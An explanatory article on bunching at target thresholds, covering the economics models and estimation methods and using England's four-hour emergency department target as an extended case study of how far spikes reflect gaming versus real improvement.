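# Bunching at target thresholds and the shape of institutional gaming

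## Why a threshold produces a spike, and how the spike is measured

Bunching is an unusual concentration of results on the passing side of a threshold, the value of a measure at which a judgement or a payment changes abruptly. Economists developed the methods for studying it on tax records, where incomes tend to cluster near the point at which a higher rate begins. They have since applied them to health insurance, mortgages, fuel-economy rules and marathon finishing times. Three cases are especially well known. Since 2004, public hospitals in England have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found a very large spike in departures just before that limit. In schools, examination marks cluster at or just above the pass mark. Listed companies' reported profits cluster at or just above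 stock-market analysts' forecasts, and *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) identified those forecasts, a positive profit and the company's own recent performance as three thresholds that executives manage their earnings to reach. The passing side is below the threshold for waiting times and above it for marks and earnings.

The height of such a spike depends on both the shape of the reward and people's willingness to game the measure, that is, to raise the measured result by means that do not serve the measure's purpose. A step reward gives the full reward on one side of a threshold and nothing on the other. A continuous reward rises a little with every small improvement in the measure, and a linear reward does so at a constant rate. The same people, equally willing to game the measure, can leave a tall spike under a step reward and no visible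 trace under a linear one. The same issue arises in AI training, where developers use both continuous scores and pass-or-fail checks.

### A bonus at a line and a bonus per point

In a simple model, everyone whose result reaches the threshold receives a bonus B, and everyone else receives nothing. A person whose honest result would fall d points short can raise it by d points at a cost of k·d²/2, where k reflects how hard the measure is to move. Because the cost rises with the square of the distance, each further point costs more than the one before. The first point may take only generous rounding, while the tenth may take a false entry in a record that somebody might check.

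Under a step reward nobody has a reason to stop halfway, since a result one point short earns as little as a result ten points short, and nobody has a reason to go past the line. A person closes the whole gap if the bonus covers the cost, k·d²/2 ≤ B, and otherwise does nothing. The condition rearranges to

d ≤ √(2B/k).

If B = 50 and k = 1, the limit is √100, or ten points. Suppose honest results are spread evenly along the scale, with 1% of people at each point. The 10% who would have finished up to ten points short all land exactly on the line, and the ten points below it are left empty. People further below the line and those who would have passed anyway do no gaming. The gaps that people close range evenly from zero to ten points and average five, so gaming averages 10% of five points, or 0.5 points per person, across the whole population.

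If a linear reward of 0.5 per point replaces the bonus, additional gaming always earns 0.5 per point, while its cost per point rises with the amount already done. The two are equal when gaming reaches 0.5 points, so everyone games by that amount, wherever they started. The average is the same as under the bonus, but there is no spike because the whole distribution moves up by half a point and keeps its shape.

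If f is the share of people at each point of the scale, average gaming is f·B/k under the step reward and b/k under a linear reward of b a point, so the two averages match whenever b = f·B. The product f·B is the average payout if everybody's result rose by one point, since 1% of people would cross the line and collect 50 each, which is 0.5 a head. A step and a slope that pay the same on average for a general one-point rise therefore produce the same total gaming, which in this model grows in proportion to the stakes. The two rewards differ in who games and at what cost. Under the step reward, a tenth of the population games heavily, and because cost rises with the square of the distance, the total cost is about 1.67 a head when averaged over the whole population. Under the linear reward it is 0.125 a head, about a thirteenth as much.

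The equality holds only while costs take this form. If gaming of any size also carries a fixed cost of 0.2, whether from conscience or from the risk of discovery, nobody games under the linear reward, because half a point of gaming brings a net gain of only 0.125 before that cost. Under the step reward, the limit falls only from 10 points to 9.98. If instead nobody can shift a result by more than two points, average gaming under the step reward falls to 0.02 points per person, because only people within two points of the line can profit, while gaming under the linear reward stays at 0.5. If some people find the measure easier to move than others, the two averages still agree, but the empty stretch below the line fills in gradually with distance instead of ending abruptly as in the simple model.

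### When nobody can aim exactly

In the model, everyone has exact control over their final figure. In practice, the figure also depends on chance, such as which questions appear on an exam or whether a hospital has a bad week. An extra point of gaming then helps only if it turns a fail into a pass. This is most likely for someone aiming right at the threshold and less likely for someone aiming further above or below it, so the return to effort forms a hump centred on the threshold.

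If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, and B = 50 and k = 1 as before, one more point raises the chance of passing by about four percentage points for someone aiming at the line. That is worth 2, so they game by two points. Someone aiming twenty points to either side games by about 0.3 points, and someone aiming thirty points away games by close to zero. Average gaming is again 0.5 points per person. Effort is still heavily concentrated near the line, but it barely shows in the histogram of results. The share of people at each point, which would be 1% everywhere without gaming, is now about 0.94% some fourteen points below the line and 1.06% some fourteen points above it, with no feature at the line itself.

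A sharp spike is therefore as much evidence of precise control as of motive, and a smooth histogram does not rule out concentrated effort. English emergency departments have that control. Gruber and colleagues describe how hospitals installed computer systems that track every patient's time in the department and flag those who reach three hours, and most employ staff to monitor these times. In tax data, bunching is more often blurred. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that real bunching tends to spread over a range instead of forming a single bar, which makes it harder to separate the people who moved from those who would have been there anyway.

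### Estimating the results without the line

In the worked example the honest distribution was known, but with real data researchers have to estimate it. They call this estimate of what the results would have been without a threshold the counterfactual distribution, and they measure the spike against it. The usual procedure goes back to 2011 work by Chetty and colleagues on Danish tax records. Kleven and Waseem (2012) extended it in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a study of Pakistani income tax, and Gruber and colleagues applied it to emergency department waits.

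The researcher begins by sorting the results into narrow bins and counting the cases in each. Gruber and colleagues had 24.7 million visits and used bins of ten minutes; Kleven and Waseem used bins of 100 rupees. Next comes a window around the threshold, wide enough to contain everybody whom the threshold might have moved. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and carries it across the gap. In the hospital study the fitted equation is

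c_j = Σ β_i·(w_j)^i + Σ γ_i·1[w_j = i] + u_j,

where c_j is the number of patients in bin j, w_j is the waiting time for that bin and u_j is an error term. The first sum, running up to the tenth power of the waiting time, is the curve. The second gives every bin inside the window a term of its own, which absorbs whatever count happens to be there and so keeps those bins from pulling on the curve. Dropping these terms afterwards leaves the counterfactual.

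Excess mass is the surplus of observed results over the curve on the passing side of the threshold, and missing mass is the shortfall on the failing side. If people only moved from one side to the other, the two must be equal, and researchers use this to choose the width of the window. Gruber and colleagues set its near edge by eye at 180 minutes, where the distribution changes, then moved the far edge outwards until the missing mass matched the excess, at 400 minutes. They measured the response by comparing average waits under the observed distribution and the curve, and found a reduction of 19 minutes for the patients affected. In the worked example, the same arithmetic correctly gives an excess of 10%, a shortfall of 10% spread over ten points, and an average move of five points.

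The estimate depends on several assumptions. The threshold must not affect the bins outside the window, because the curve is fitted to them. This is a safer assumption for taxpayers, who decide separately, than for a hospital, where the same doctors treat the patients near the limit and all the others. The threshold also must not cause people to leave the data altogether. Kleven and Waseem judged such exits unlikely in Pakistan, since the tax rate at most cutoffs rose by only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points and the people concerned had high incomes. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, showed that the standard method can also go wrong when each year's result depends on the previous year's. In his application to charities, it overestimated the bunching.

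The procedure also requires judgement. Kleven and Waseem chose the window and the degree of the polynomial so that the counterfactual would look credible next to the observed data, then checked how much other choices changed the estimate. They also had to account for taxpayers' preference for round numbers. Pakistani incomes cluster at prominent round figures with or without a tax cutoff there, and without a correction they would have counted this clustering as a response to tax.

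### Notches and kinks

Economists call a step reward a notch, meaning a point at which the level of the reward jumps. At a kink, the level is continuous and only the slope changes. Kleven (2016) organised his review of the field, *Bunching*, around this distinction. *Buenas Notches*, an article in a tax journal, gives the American health programme Medicaid as an example of a notch, because people who earn more than a certain amount lose their entitlement. An ordinary graduated income tax has kinks, because crossing into a higher bracket raises the tax only on the income above the cutoff.

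A kink produces a much weaker spike than a notch. Suppose the reward in the model above rises by 0.5 a point up to the line and then stops rising. People who would have finished more than half a point below the line still game by half a point, and people above it do not game. Only those who would have finished within half a point below the line stop exactly on it, and they make up 0.5% of the population, compared with 10% under the notch. The kink also leaves no empty stretch below the line.

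Kleven and Waseem could observe the difference directly because Pakistan's income tax had notches and then largely lost them for wage earners. Each bracket had its own rate, which applied to a person's whole income. For example, if the rate rose from 5% to 7.5% above 100,000 rupees, a person earning 100,000 would keep 95,000, but a person earning 101,000 would keep only 93,425. Nobody would gain by earning between 100,000 and about 102,700, whatever their tastes, because earning 100,000 would give them more money and more leisure. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp spikes below the cutoffs and missing mass above them. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose between the notched schedule and one with kinks, which replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes for anyone minimising tax. The spikes and missing mass at the old cutoffs disappeared. Small spikes formed at some of the new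 kinks, but they were not statistically significant.

The stretch of income that nobody should choose is not empty, and the number of people in it is a measure of inertia. About 90% of the wage earners there, and between 50% and 80% of the self-employed, did not move out of it. Some did not know the schedule, and others could not easily change what they earned. If nine people in ten fail to respond even where they would lose nothing by responding, the visible spike is about a tenth of what it would be if everybody noticed and could adjust. Kleven and Waseem scaled up their estimates accordingly. They regard the scaled figure as a lower bound, since people further from the cutoff have less to gain by moving and are probably even more inert.

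The size of a spike alone is thus a poor guide to motive. In the worked example, a spike of 5% could arise in two ways. In the first, the bonus is 50, which puts everyone within ten points of the threshold in reach, but only half of them respond. In the second, the bonus is 12.5, which reduces the reach to five points, and everyone within it responds. Average gaming is 0.25 points per head in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The two cases also differ on the failing side of the threshold, which is half-empty over ten points in the first and completely empty over five in the second, so measuring that gap distinguishes them. A kink provides no such second measurement.

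### How much a single spike can establish

Scaling for inertia still takes the counterfactual curve as given, and that curve is a guess about the part of the distribution that nobody can observe. The same 10% spike can imply different amounts of gaming, depending on the curve. If 1% of people would honestly have finished at each point just below the line, the people in the spike came from up to ten points below it, and gaming averages 0.5 points per person across the whole population. If 2% would have, they came from up to five points below, and the average is 0.25. If 0.5% would have, they came from up to twenty points below, and the average is 1.

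Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem about kinks. The quantity that tax economists want is the elasticity, the percentage by which reported income changes when the share of an extra dollar that people keep changes by one percent. In the standard model the share of people at a kink is

P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from 0 to s·e,

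where s is the size of the change in incentive, e is the elasticity and f is the counterfactual density of income, on a logarithmic scale measured from the threshold. The data supply one number, P, and there are two unknowns, e and f. Blomquist and colleagues proved that for any positive elasticity whatever there is a smooth distribution of tastes that reproduces the observed distribution of incomes exactly, away from the kink as well as at it. Making the kink smaller does not help. What a spike does establish, provided that the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, is that the elasticity is above zero. People respond, but the spike does not fix by how much.

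Notches require fewer assumptions in theory. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022) showed in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* that the width of the empty interval beyond a notch determines the elasticity without any assumption about the shape of the counterfactual. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that such empty intervals do not appear in real data. In Pakistan, for example, the intervals are crowded. Once inertia fills the gap, researchers must again infer its true width.

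Their reanalysis of American tax returns from the 1960s, at a kink where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16%, shows how much this matters in practice. They applied two established estimators, Saez's and that of Chetty and colleagues, and also computed bounds that assume only that the hidden density stays between its values at the two edges of the window.

| Window, dollars either side of the kink | Saez's method | Chetty's method | Bounds on the elasticity |
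|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| 2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| 3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| 4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

Changing only the window changes Saez's estimate by a factor of more than four, and with the narrowest window the estimate from Chetty's method falls outside the bounds. A reader who saw only one estimate from the table, with a small standard error, would not know how much the results depend on the window.

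Economists have answered the critique by stating openly what they assume about the hidden stretch. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the density may rise or fall there and report the range of elasticities that remains. For married, self-employed Americans near a kink in a tax credit for low earners, a conservative limit gives an elasticity of at least 0.48, compared with the older method's single estimate of 0.77. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, assumes that the distribution is free of certain kinds of bulge and proposes checking this on a reference distribution, such as incomes before the threshold existed. Two thirds of the 27 published bunching studies he reviewed already displayed such a distribution. His condition held in most but not all of the studies, and failures were more common where the measure was something other than money,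 which is a reason for caution with waiting times and exam marks. His bounds also widen when the bunching is diffuse. None of this refutes the theorem. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, bounds of this sort rest on prior beliefs about how people differ, which economic theory does not settle, so two researchers with different beliefs will draw different bounds from the same spike.

Evidence from outside the single spike is stronger. Blomquist and colleagues also proved that if the same population faces two different schedules and its tastes stay the same, the elasticity can be identified from the two whole distributions together. A threshold that moves provides an especially clear test. In *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, Lu, Wang and Xie (2026) studied a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing outpatient care above an annual cap. The cap rose from 600 to 800 renminbi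 between 2011 and 2012, and the spike in spending moved with it. At the old 600 mark, their method found a response of 1 renminbi in 2012, effectively nothing, compared with 174 for the person furthest above the cap who still cut back to it. Their comparison group, members of an employees' scheme with far higher caps, showed no irregularity in spending at either figure. In the hospital study, Gruber and colleagues had no systematic data on English emergency waits from before the target, because none exist. They could only observe that a large American hospital without a four-hour rule shows no spike at four hours, and they acknowledge that differences in aims and technology make it an imperfect comparison.

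A separate problem arises when few people bunch. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, October 2026), a theoretical paper, examines what happens as the change in incentive at a kink shrinks. People move less far, which reduces the ambiguity about the hidden density, but fewer people move, which makes the estimate noisier. Conventional confidence intervals can then fail badly. If a sample contains no bunchers, the usual formula returns an elasticity of exactly zero with an interval of no width. When the expected number of bunchers is two, this happens about 14% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval can be right at most 86% of the time. Huang also shows that when many people are at the threshold for reasons unrelated to the policy, a spike can be measured very precisely and still be weak evidence about behaviour. He proposes an interval that remains valid in all these cases but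 is often very wide, and he has tested it only on simulated data. With millions of hospital visits, there are plenty of cases at the four-hour line, so the shape of the counterfactual is the larger worry there. Where the units are whole hospitals or schools, and only a handful finish near a pass mark in any year, the shortage of cases is likely to matter as well.

### What a spike can consist of

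The model of the bonus doesn't require anyone to cheat. The cost k·d²/2 could be that of honest extra work, and the spike would look the same. Even a perfect estimate of the excess mass measures only how many results moved, and results can move because of real improvement, changed priorities or relabelling. Some of the apparent excess may also come from how the data were built.

Real improvement means that what the measure stands for got better, such as a patient being seen sooner or a pupil learning more. The natural test is to look at something the threshold does not reward. In the Chinese insurance data, Lu and colleagues found that people who would have spent well past the cap made 6.7 outpatient visits a year instead of 15.7. This was hardly an improvement for the patients, but it was a real change in their care, recorded in bills that came directly from the clinics.

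When priorities change, cases near the threshold gain at the expense of others. A hospital may hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes and leave a new arrival waiting. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by checking whether new patients waited longer when many others were close to the limit. Patients likely to need more than three hours were held up disproportionately, while those likely to need less were not. This means that staff did turn from the longer cases to patients about to breach the limit. Whether to call this gaming depends on the purpose of the measure. Attending to the longest-waiting patient helps if the purpose is to prevent very long waits, but may defeat the purpose if it is to treat the sickest first.

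Relabelling, which changes only the record, is the clearest form of gaming, and the best check on it is an independent record. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, which are much harder to falsify, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. For the English hospitals, Gruber and colleagues argued against relabelling by pointing out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, exposing themselves to fines and public criticism that a little more recoding would have spared them. This is good evidence that hospitals could not rewrite waiting times at will, but weaker evidence against moderate recoding, which may have been all they could get away with. Gruber and colleagues also found that hospital admissions and treatment costs jump at four hours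 along with the recorded times, which is harder to explain by clerical work alone.

A spike can appear at a threshold even if nobody responds to it. People often report incomes as round numbers, and thresholds tend to be round numbers too. A density that climbs steeply can also look like a sudden break in a histogram, which is one of the objections to the spike in company earnings. The surest way to rule out these artefacts is to check a comparison group with the same recording habits and a different threshold, because an artefact would appear in its data too. For example, members of the Chinese employees' scheme could easily have run up bills of exactly 600 or 800 renminbi, but did so no more often than a smooth curve would predict.

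## Four-hour waits in English emergency departments

### The rule and its enforcement

In 2000, the British government's plan for the National Health Service (NHS) promised that by 2004 no patient would wait more than four hours "from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge". The limit covers the whole visit, including examination and treatment, not just the wait to see a doctor. Some patients need longer for medical reasons, so the final rule, which came into force at the end of 2004, required hospitals to meet the limit for 98% of patients. The government lowered this requirement to 95% in November 2010.

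According to Gruber and colleagues, a hospital that got fewer than 95% of its patients out within four hours in any week of 2011/12 paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who stayed longer, when the average payment for treating an emergency patient was about $140. The fine fell to $170 in 2015. At the original rate, a hospital below 95% saved about $300 by getting a patient out after 3 hours 59 minutes instead of 4 hours 1 minute, but saved nothing by getting a patient out after one hour instead of three. The fine therefore created a step reward for each patient, with the weekly 95% target as a second threshold for the whole hospital.

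Politicians and newspapers judged the health service by the four-hour figure, and managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. Interviews by Gruber and colleagues with managers, doctors and regulators suggest that hospitals tried each day to meet the four-hour limit for as many patients as possible, even after they had secured 95%.

Staff felt this pressure through the tracking screens. A medical student wrote that in one department a patient's name would light up "like a Christmas tree" at three hours, and managers would start to appear at about three and a half. The student thought the managers cared about the clock and not the patient. A nurse who had worked under the old system, however, remembered people lying on trolleys for 12 hours. Each account is one person's recollection, but together they illustrate the dispute over whether the target made hospitals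 treat people sooner or only made them move people.

### Evidence from the first years

Long stays became much rarer even before the rule was fully in force. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported in *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) that the share of patients staying over four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Mason and colleagues later found a similar change in 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals. According to a summary of their study in the systematic review *Emergency department crowding*, the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3% over four years, and the median stay of admitted patients fell by 25 minutes.

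The share of patients who waited less than four hours is only a partial baseline, because it would change by the same amount whether 18% of patients went from five hours to three or from 4 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 55. The early figures also come from a period when hospitals were already responding to measurement. Departments brought in special measures for a national monitoring week in March 2003, and Munro, Mason and Nicholl (2006), in *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, surveyed every department in England to find out which measures had worked best.

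Researchers therefore turned to the full distribution of waits. Locker and Mason (2005), in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, collected records from major English departments for April 2004, and a follow-up letter by Mason and colleagues examined activity in the last 20 minutes before the limit. By the time official data for 2007–08 appeared, previous studies had shown bunching before the limit, as the website Straight Statistics noted in *Whiling away the hours in A&E* (accident and emergency, the usual British name for these departments). Typically, 6% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit.

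The same data showed large differences between trusts, the NHS organisations that run one or more hospitals each. In nine trusts, 9% or more of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Some others had no surge, because their departments dealt with most people quickly and few stayed beyond three hours. All these trusts faced the same limit, so the shape of the reward cannot explain why their spikes differed. A department whose patients would mostly have left by three hours has few people to move out just before the limit. A tall spike therefore indicates that a department was running close to the limit as well as responding to it.

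By 2011–13, the national share of patients leaving in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit had passed 10%, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a commentary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three economists behind the main study of the target have worked. The two datasets may not cover quite the same departments, but they give no sign that the spike faded as hospitals got used to the target or after the government relaxed it to 95%.

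### How many patients moved

The main study, by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, covers 14.7 million patients who made 24.7 million visits to 184 major departments between April 2011 and March 2013. It leaves out walk-in centres and specialist clinics, where waits rarely approach four hours. The average reduction of 19 minutes for patients in the 180-to-400-minute window comes from the 2018 version. Gruber and colleagues raised it to 21 minutes in a 2019 revision and kept that figure in the article published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023.

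The target reduced waits by an average of 7 minutes across all visits, but Gruber and colleagues estimated a reduction of 59 minutes for patients whose waits it brought from over four hours to under four. So staff did more than hurry along people who were about to miss the limit by a few minutes.

These averages also give a rough estimate of how many visits the target brought under four hours. If the whole 7-minute reduction came from patients whose waits each fell by 59 minutes, those patients made up about 12% of all visits. Roughly 5% of visits still exceeded four hours, so about 17% would have done so without the target. About a third of visits fell inside the window (7 divided by 21). Subtracting the 5% that exceeded four hours leaves 28% that ended in the fourth hour, and about two in five of those would otherwise have lasted more than four hours (12 divided by 28).

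The 17% is lower than the 23% of 2002, as expected, because it covers only the short-run effect of removing the four-hour threshold. Gruber and colleagues assumed that hospitals would keep the staff, computers and routines they had by then. Some of those exist only because of the target, so its full effect since 2000 would include them. Nobody can calculate that effect without earlier records of individual waits or a part of the country where the rule didn't apply.

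The estimate also assumes that the target did not affect visits shorter than three hours. If staff delayed quick cases to speed up slow ones, the method overstates the reduction because it misses those delays. If they sped up every visit because they could not tell on arrival which would run late, it understates the reduction. Gruber and colleagues compared busy periods with quiet ones, because the limit is harder to meet when a department is busy. Severe and mild cases both took longer at busy times, but the gap between them hardly changed, which suggests that departments did not change their priorities as the target became harder to meet. The results also changed little when the window started anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes.

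### Separating who moved from how staff treated them

Hospital admissions spike at four hours too. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye pointed out that patients who leave just before the limit are more likely to go to a ward than those who leave just after it. This could happen without any doctor changing a decision. People who need a long time in the department are more often ill enough to admit, so when staff move them out in the fourth hour instead of later, the admission rate just before the limit rises. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. The rest of the spike is the distortion effect, in which the target changes the decision a patient receives.

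To separate the two, they calculated the outcome that the change in patients alone would have produced:

expected outcome = ρ·A + (1 − ρ)·M.

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving in the fourth hour who would have left then anyway. A is the average outcome those patients would have had without the target, and M is the same average for patients whose departure the target brought forward into that hour. The distortion effect is the observed outcome minus the expected outcome.

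In an invented example, 60 of every 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then anyway, and 30% of those 60 would have been admitted to a ward. Staff brought the other 40 forward, and half of them would have been admitted in any case. The expected admission rate is therefore 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. The rise from 30% to 38% is a composition effect, caused entirely by the change in which patients leave in that hour. If the hospital actually admits 43%, the other five points reflect distortion of the admission decisions themselves.

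Nobody observes A or M in real data, so Gruber and colleagues estimated both by applying the same curve-fitting method to the average outcome at each length of wait. They estimated M from patients who stayed past four hours, assuming that these patients resemble those whom staff brought forward.

| Outcome for patients leaving in the fourth hour | Expected from the mix of patients | Distortion effect | As a share of the expected value |
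|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points | +12.2% |
| Sent home | 47.2% | −3.3 points | −7.0% |
| Referred elsewhere | 15.0% | −1.3 points | −8.9% |
| Tests in the department | 2.37 | +0.11 | +4.6% |
| Days as an inpatient | 2.30 | +0.04 (not significant) | +1.5% |
| Inpatient cost over 30 days | $2,414 | +$126 | +5.2% |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points | −13.8% |
| Died within 90 days | 4.8% | −0.4 points | −7.9% |
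| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points (weakly significant) | −3.1% |

These are the 2018 estimates. The 2019 text repeats the main ones, and the published abstract again gives a 14% fall in mortality.

### Admissions that stop the clock

Admitting a patient ends the emergency visit, even if the patient doesn't need a bed. Gruber and colleagues found no significant rise in time spent on a ward or in the number of procedures, and concluded that many of the extra admissions were placeholders.

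These patients could still have received care even though the average increase of 0.035 days was not significant. Spread over 4.6 extra admissions per 100 patients, that increase comes to about three-quarters of a day for each extra admission, with a margin of error reaching nearly three days. The average inpatient in this sample stayed 5.4 days, well outside that margin, so the extra admissions were clearly shorter than normal ones. This fits a patient who spends a night under observation and goes home.

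The extra admissions still cost money. If they accounted for the whole rise in inpatient costs, the government paid about $2,700 for each, compared with about $4,600 for the average inpatient over the same 30 days. These sums are standard fees, so the care may have cost the hospital much less. A hospital that admitted a borderline patient at 3 hours 55 minutes could therefore avoid a fine and collect a fee. Straight Statistics had suggested that hospitals might be admitting patients for the fee, but called this guesswork. The fee cannot explain the spike by itself, since it was the same at three hours as at five, but it did make admission a more attractive way to stop the clock.

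A more charitable explanation fits the figures equally well. A doctor who is unsure about a patient with chest pain might want to watch him for another two hours. If only ten minutes remain before the four-hour limit, the doctor has to send him home or admit him, and admission is the more cautious choice. The rise in tests also supports this explanation, because an extra scan or blood test can replace a period of observation. The patient then gets much the same observation in a different room, though it costs more, and the admission is gaming only in the sense that the limit determined its timing.

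### Fewer deaths

The fall in mortality is the most surprising result in the study. Among patients leaving in the fourth hour, deaths within 30 days were about 14% lower than expected from the mix of patients. The standard error is about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The estimated effect on deaths within a year is much less certain, and the best-known figures depend on it. The IFS used the estimated fall of 0.3 percentage points to calculate that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The estimated cost of $43,000 per year of life saved is the extra $129 in total costs per patient divided by the same 0.003. The margin of error on the fall runs from roughly zero to twice the central figure, so both results are very uncertain. The cost estimate also assumes that each death avoided adds exactly one year of life and leads to no later medical costs.

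The target both shortened waits and increased admissions, so either could have explained the fall in mortality. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues looked for groups of patients in which one had changed more than the other. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe ones had larger reductions in waits and mortality, but no larger increases in admissions. The researchers then sorted days by how full the wards were. On crowded days hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but waits and mortality fell by about as much as on quiet days. In both comparisons, the fall in mortality tracked the reduction in waits rather than the increase in admissions.

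The pattern across illnesses supports this. The IFS reports the largest reductions for sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, where an hour can matter a great deal. It found no effect for several cancers, which are just as serious but less urgent in an emergency department.

Gruber and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive, not as proof, and there are reasons to agree. The target also led to more tests, and neither comparison separates the benefit of an earlier test from that of a shorter wait. The working papers also contain errors in the calculation meant to show that the sizes of the effects match. They put the effect of each minute saved at 0.001 percentage points, then derive a reduction of 2.2 points from 19 minutes, which is over a hundred times too large. They compare this with a main estimate of "3-4 percentage points", although their own table gives 0.3 to 0.4.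 The comparisons support a link between shorter waits and fewer deaths but do not establish that shorter waits account for the whole 14%.

### What the no-selection assumption carries

The mortality result depends heavily on the assumption that patients brought forward resemble those who stayed past four hours. Suppose a doctor has two patients close to the limit, one stable and one whose blood pressure is falling. She sends the stable one to a ward and keeps the other in the department until he is fit to move. If this happens often, the people left after four hours are sicker than those who left before. A prediction based on them will overstate how many of the patients brought forward would have died, and the target will appear to have saved lives when staff have only sorted patients by how ill they were.

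To test for this, Gruber and colleagues ran the same calculation on characteristics that hospitals cannot alter. As they explain in their VoxEU article, staff can choose to bring older patients forward but cannot change a patient's age. Any distortion effect on age must therefore be a sign of selection. They found a difference of 0.4 years on an average of about 46, which is within the margin of error, and no significant difference in the share arriving by ambulance. The test failed for sex, since the share of men was half a percentage point lower than expected. It also failed for a measure of earlier illness added in the 2019 version, which was based on hospital admissions in the previous 12 months. Patients whom staff brought forward scored about 4% higher on this measure, meaning they had been somewhat less healthy.

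The failure on earlier illness is less damaging than it sounds, because if staff favoured sicker patients, the method would predict too few deaths among them and so underestimate the target's benefit. Gruber and colleagues also used all these characteristics to predict each patient's risk of death, and found no significant difference in predicted risk.

The prediction explains only 6% of the variation in who died, in both the 2018 and 2019 versions, so it could miss selection by doctors. A doctor at the bedside knows the test results and how the patient looks, and could select on those without the selection showing up in age, sex or medical history. The averages given earlier suggest that if two in five of the patients leaving in the fourth hour had been brought forward, their risk of dying within 30 days would have to be about one percentage point lower than the method assumes to remove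 the whole effect. That would be strong selection, given an average risk of 2.9%, though a doctor who held back only the most unstable patients might produce some of it.

Selection that strong seems doubtful. Gruber and colleagues calculated that only three or four patients in a typical department are near the limit at any moment, with about 3.5 doctors on shift, so a doctor seldom has several such patients to choose between. The staffing figure comes from the roughly 40% of trusts that answered a request for data. In their simulations, even modest selection produced a pronounced dip in the results just after four hours, but the real data on age contain no such dip. The cancer results are also evidence against strong selection, because a general habit of moving healthier patients first should have lowered mortality among cancer patients too. On balance the evidence favours a real reduction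 in deaths, though its size is more uncertain than the standard error suggests.

### Why recoding is an unlikely explanation

If clerks wrote down false times, patients gained nothing. Gruber and colleagues (2019) tested the records for this directly, using a method Locker and Mason had used, in addition to arguing from the narrow misses and the jumps in admissions and costs. If the recorded times are accurate, the number of minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 equally often, whereas people who invent times tend to favour certain digits. Compared with an even spread of last digits, fewer than 1% of records looked miscoded.

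This test would not catch a clerk who varied the false minutes carefully. A jump in admissions at four hours does not exclude recoding either. If a clerk recorded patients who had left after five hours as all leaving at 3 hours 55 minutes, their high admission rate would move with them and produce a jump through a composition effect. But recoding the times of otherwise similar patients should produce no distortion effect, so the 4.6 points of extra admissions left after the adjustment are evidence against recoding.

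Even those come from the hospital's own records, which are also used to calculate the costs. The data on deaths, however, come from the Office for National Statistics, and a hospital cannot lower the number of deaths by changing a recorded time. If the no-selection assumption roughly holds, the fall in mortality is therefore the best evidence that something changed for patients as well as in the records.

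### Placeholder admissions and shorter waits in the same spike

The spike at four hours contained both gaming and real improvement. Of every 100 patients who left in the fourth hour, an estimated 42 would otherwise have left later, and there were between four and five extra admissions. Even if every extra admission was a patient moved forward just to meet the target, these patients made up only about one in nine of those moved. The rest received the same kind of decision they would have received later.

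The ratio from this division would be lower if some of the extra admissions were patients who would have left before four hours anyway. Rushing could also have made some decisions worse even where the type of decision stayed the same, and some of the time saved came from newly arrived patients who were likely to need more than three hours. But the mortality figures already include any harm from hurried decisions, so they are evidence against serious harm overall.

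Without the data on admissions and deaths, an observer could have read the same spike as evidence of mass falsification or of a major management success. The placeholder admissions added about 5% to inpatient payments, but the same rule, acting in the same hour of the visit, probably also reduced deaths substantially.

The IFS suggested in 2020 that such a crude limit might have worked because some patients who need urgent treatment do not look urgent when they arrive. A limit that applies to nearly everyone gets them seen before anybody has identified the problem. A target for named conditions such as stroke would miss some of these patients and would give hospitals a reason to manipulate diagnoses. The health secretary had by then indicated that the government might drop the limit, and officials were considering alternatives, including one based on the average wait.

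### The limit since 2013

Most hospitals were meeting the standard in the years that Gruber and colleagues studied. By December 2019 only 79.8% of patients left within four hours, then the lowest share on record. In 2025–26 the national figure was 74.9%, and in July 2026 no trust with a major department reached 95%.

A quarter of patients now stay longer than four hours. That is slightly more than in 2002, before the target took effect, and well above the estimated 17% or so who would have done so in 2011–13 without it. The comparison with 2011–13 is approximate because national figures can include walk-in centres, where visits are short, while the estimate covers only major departments.

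The decline does not show whether the spike persists. The estimates by Gruber and colleagues stop in March 2013. The national figure gives only the percentage of patients who left within four hours, so a department at 75% could have a tall spike just before the limit or no spike at all.

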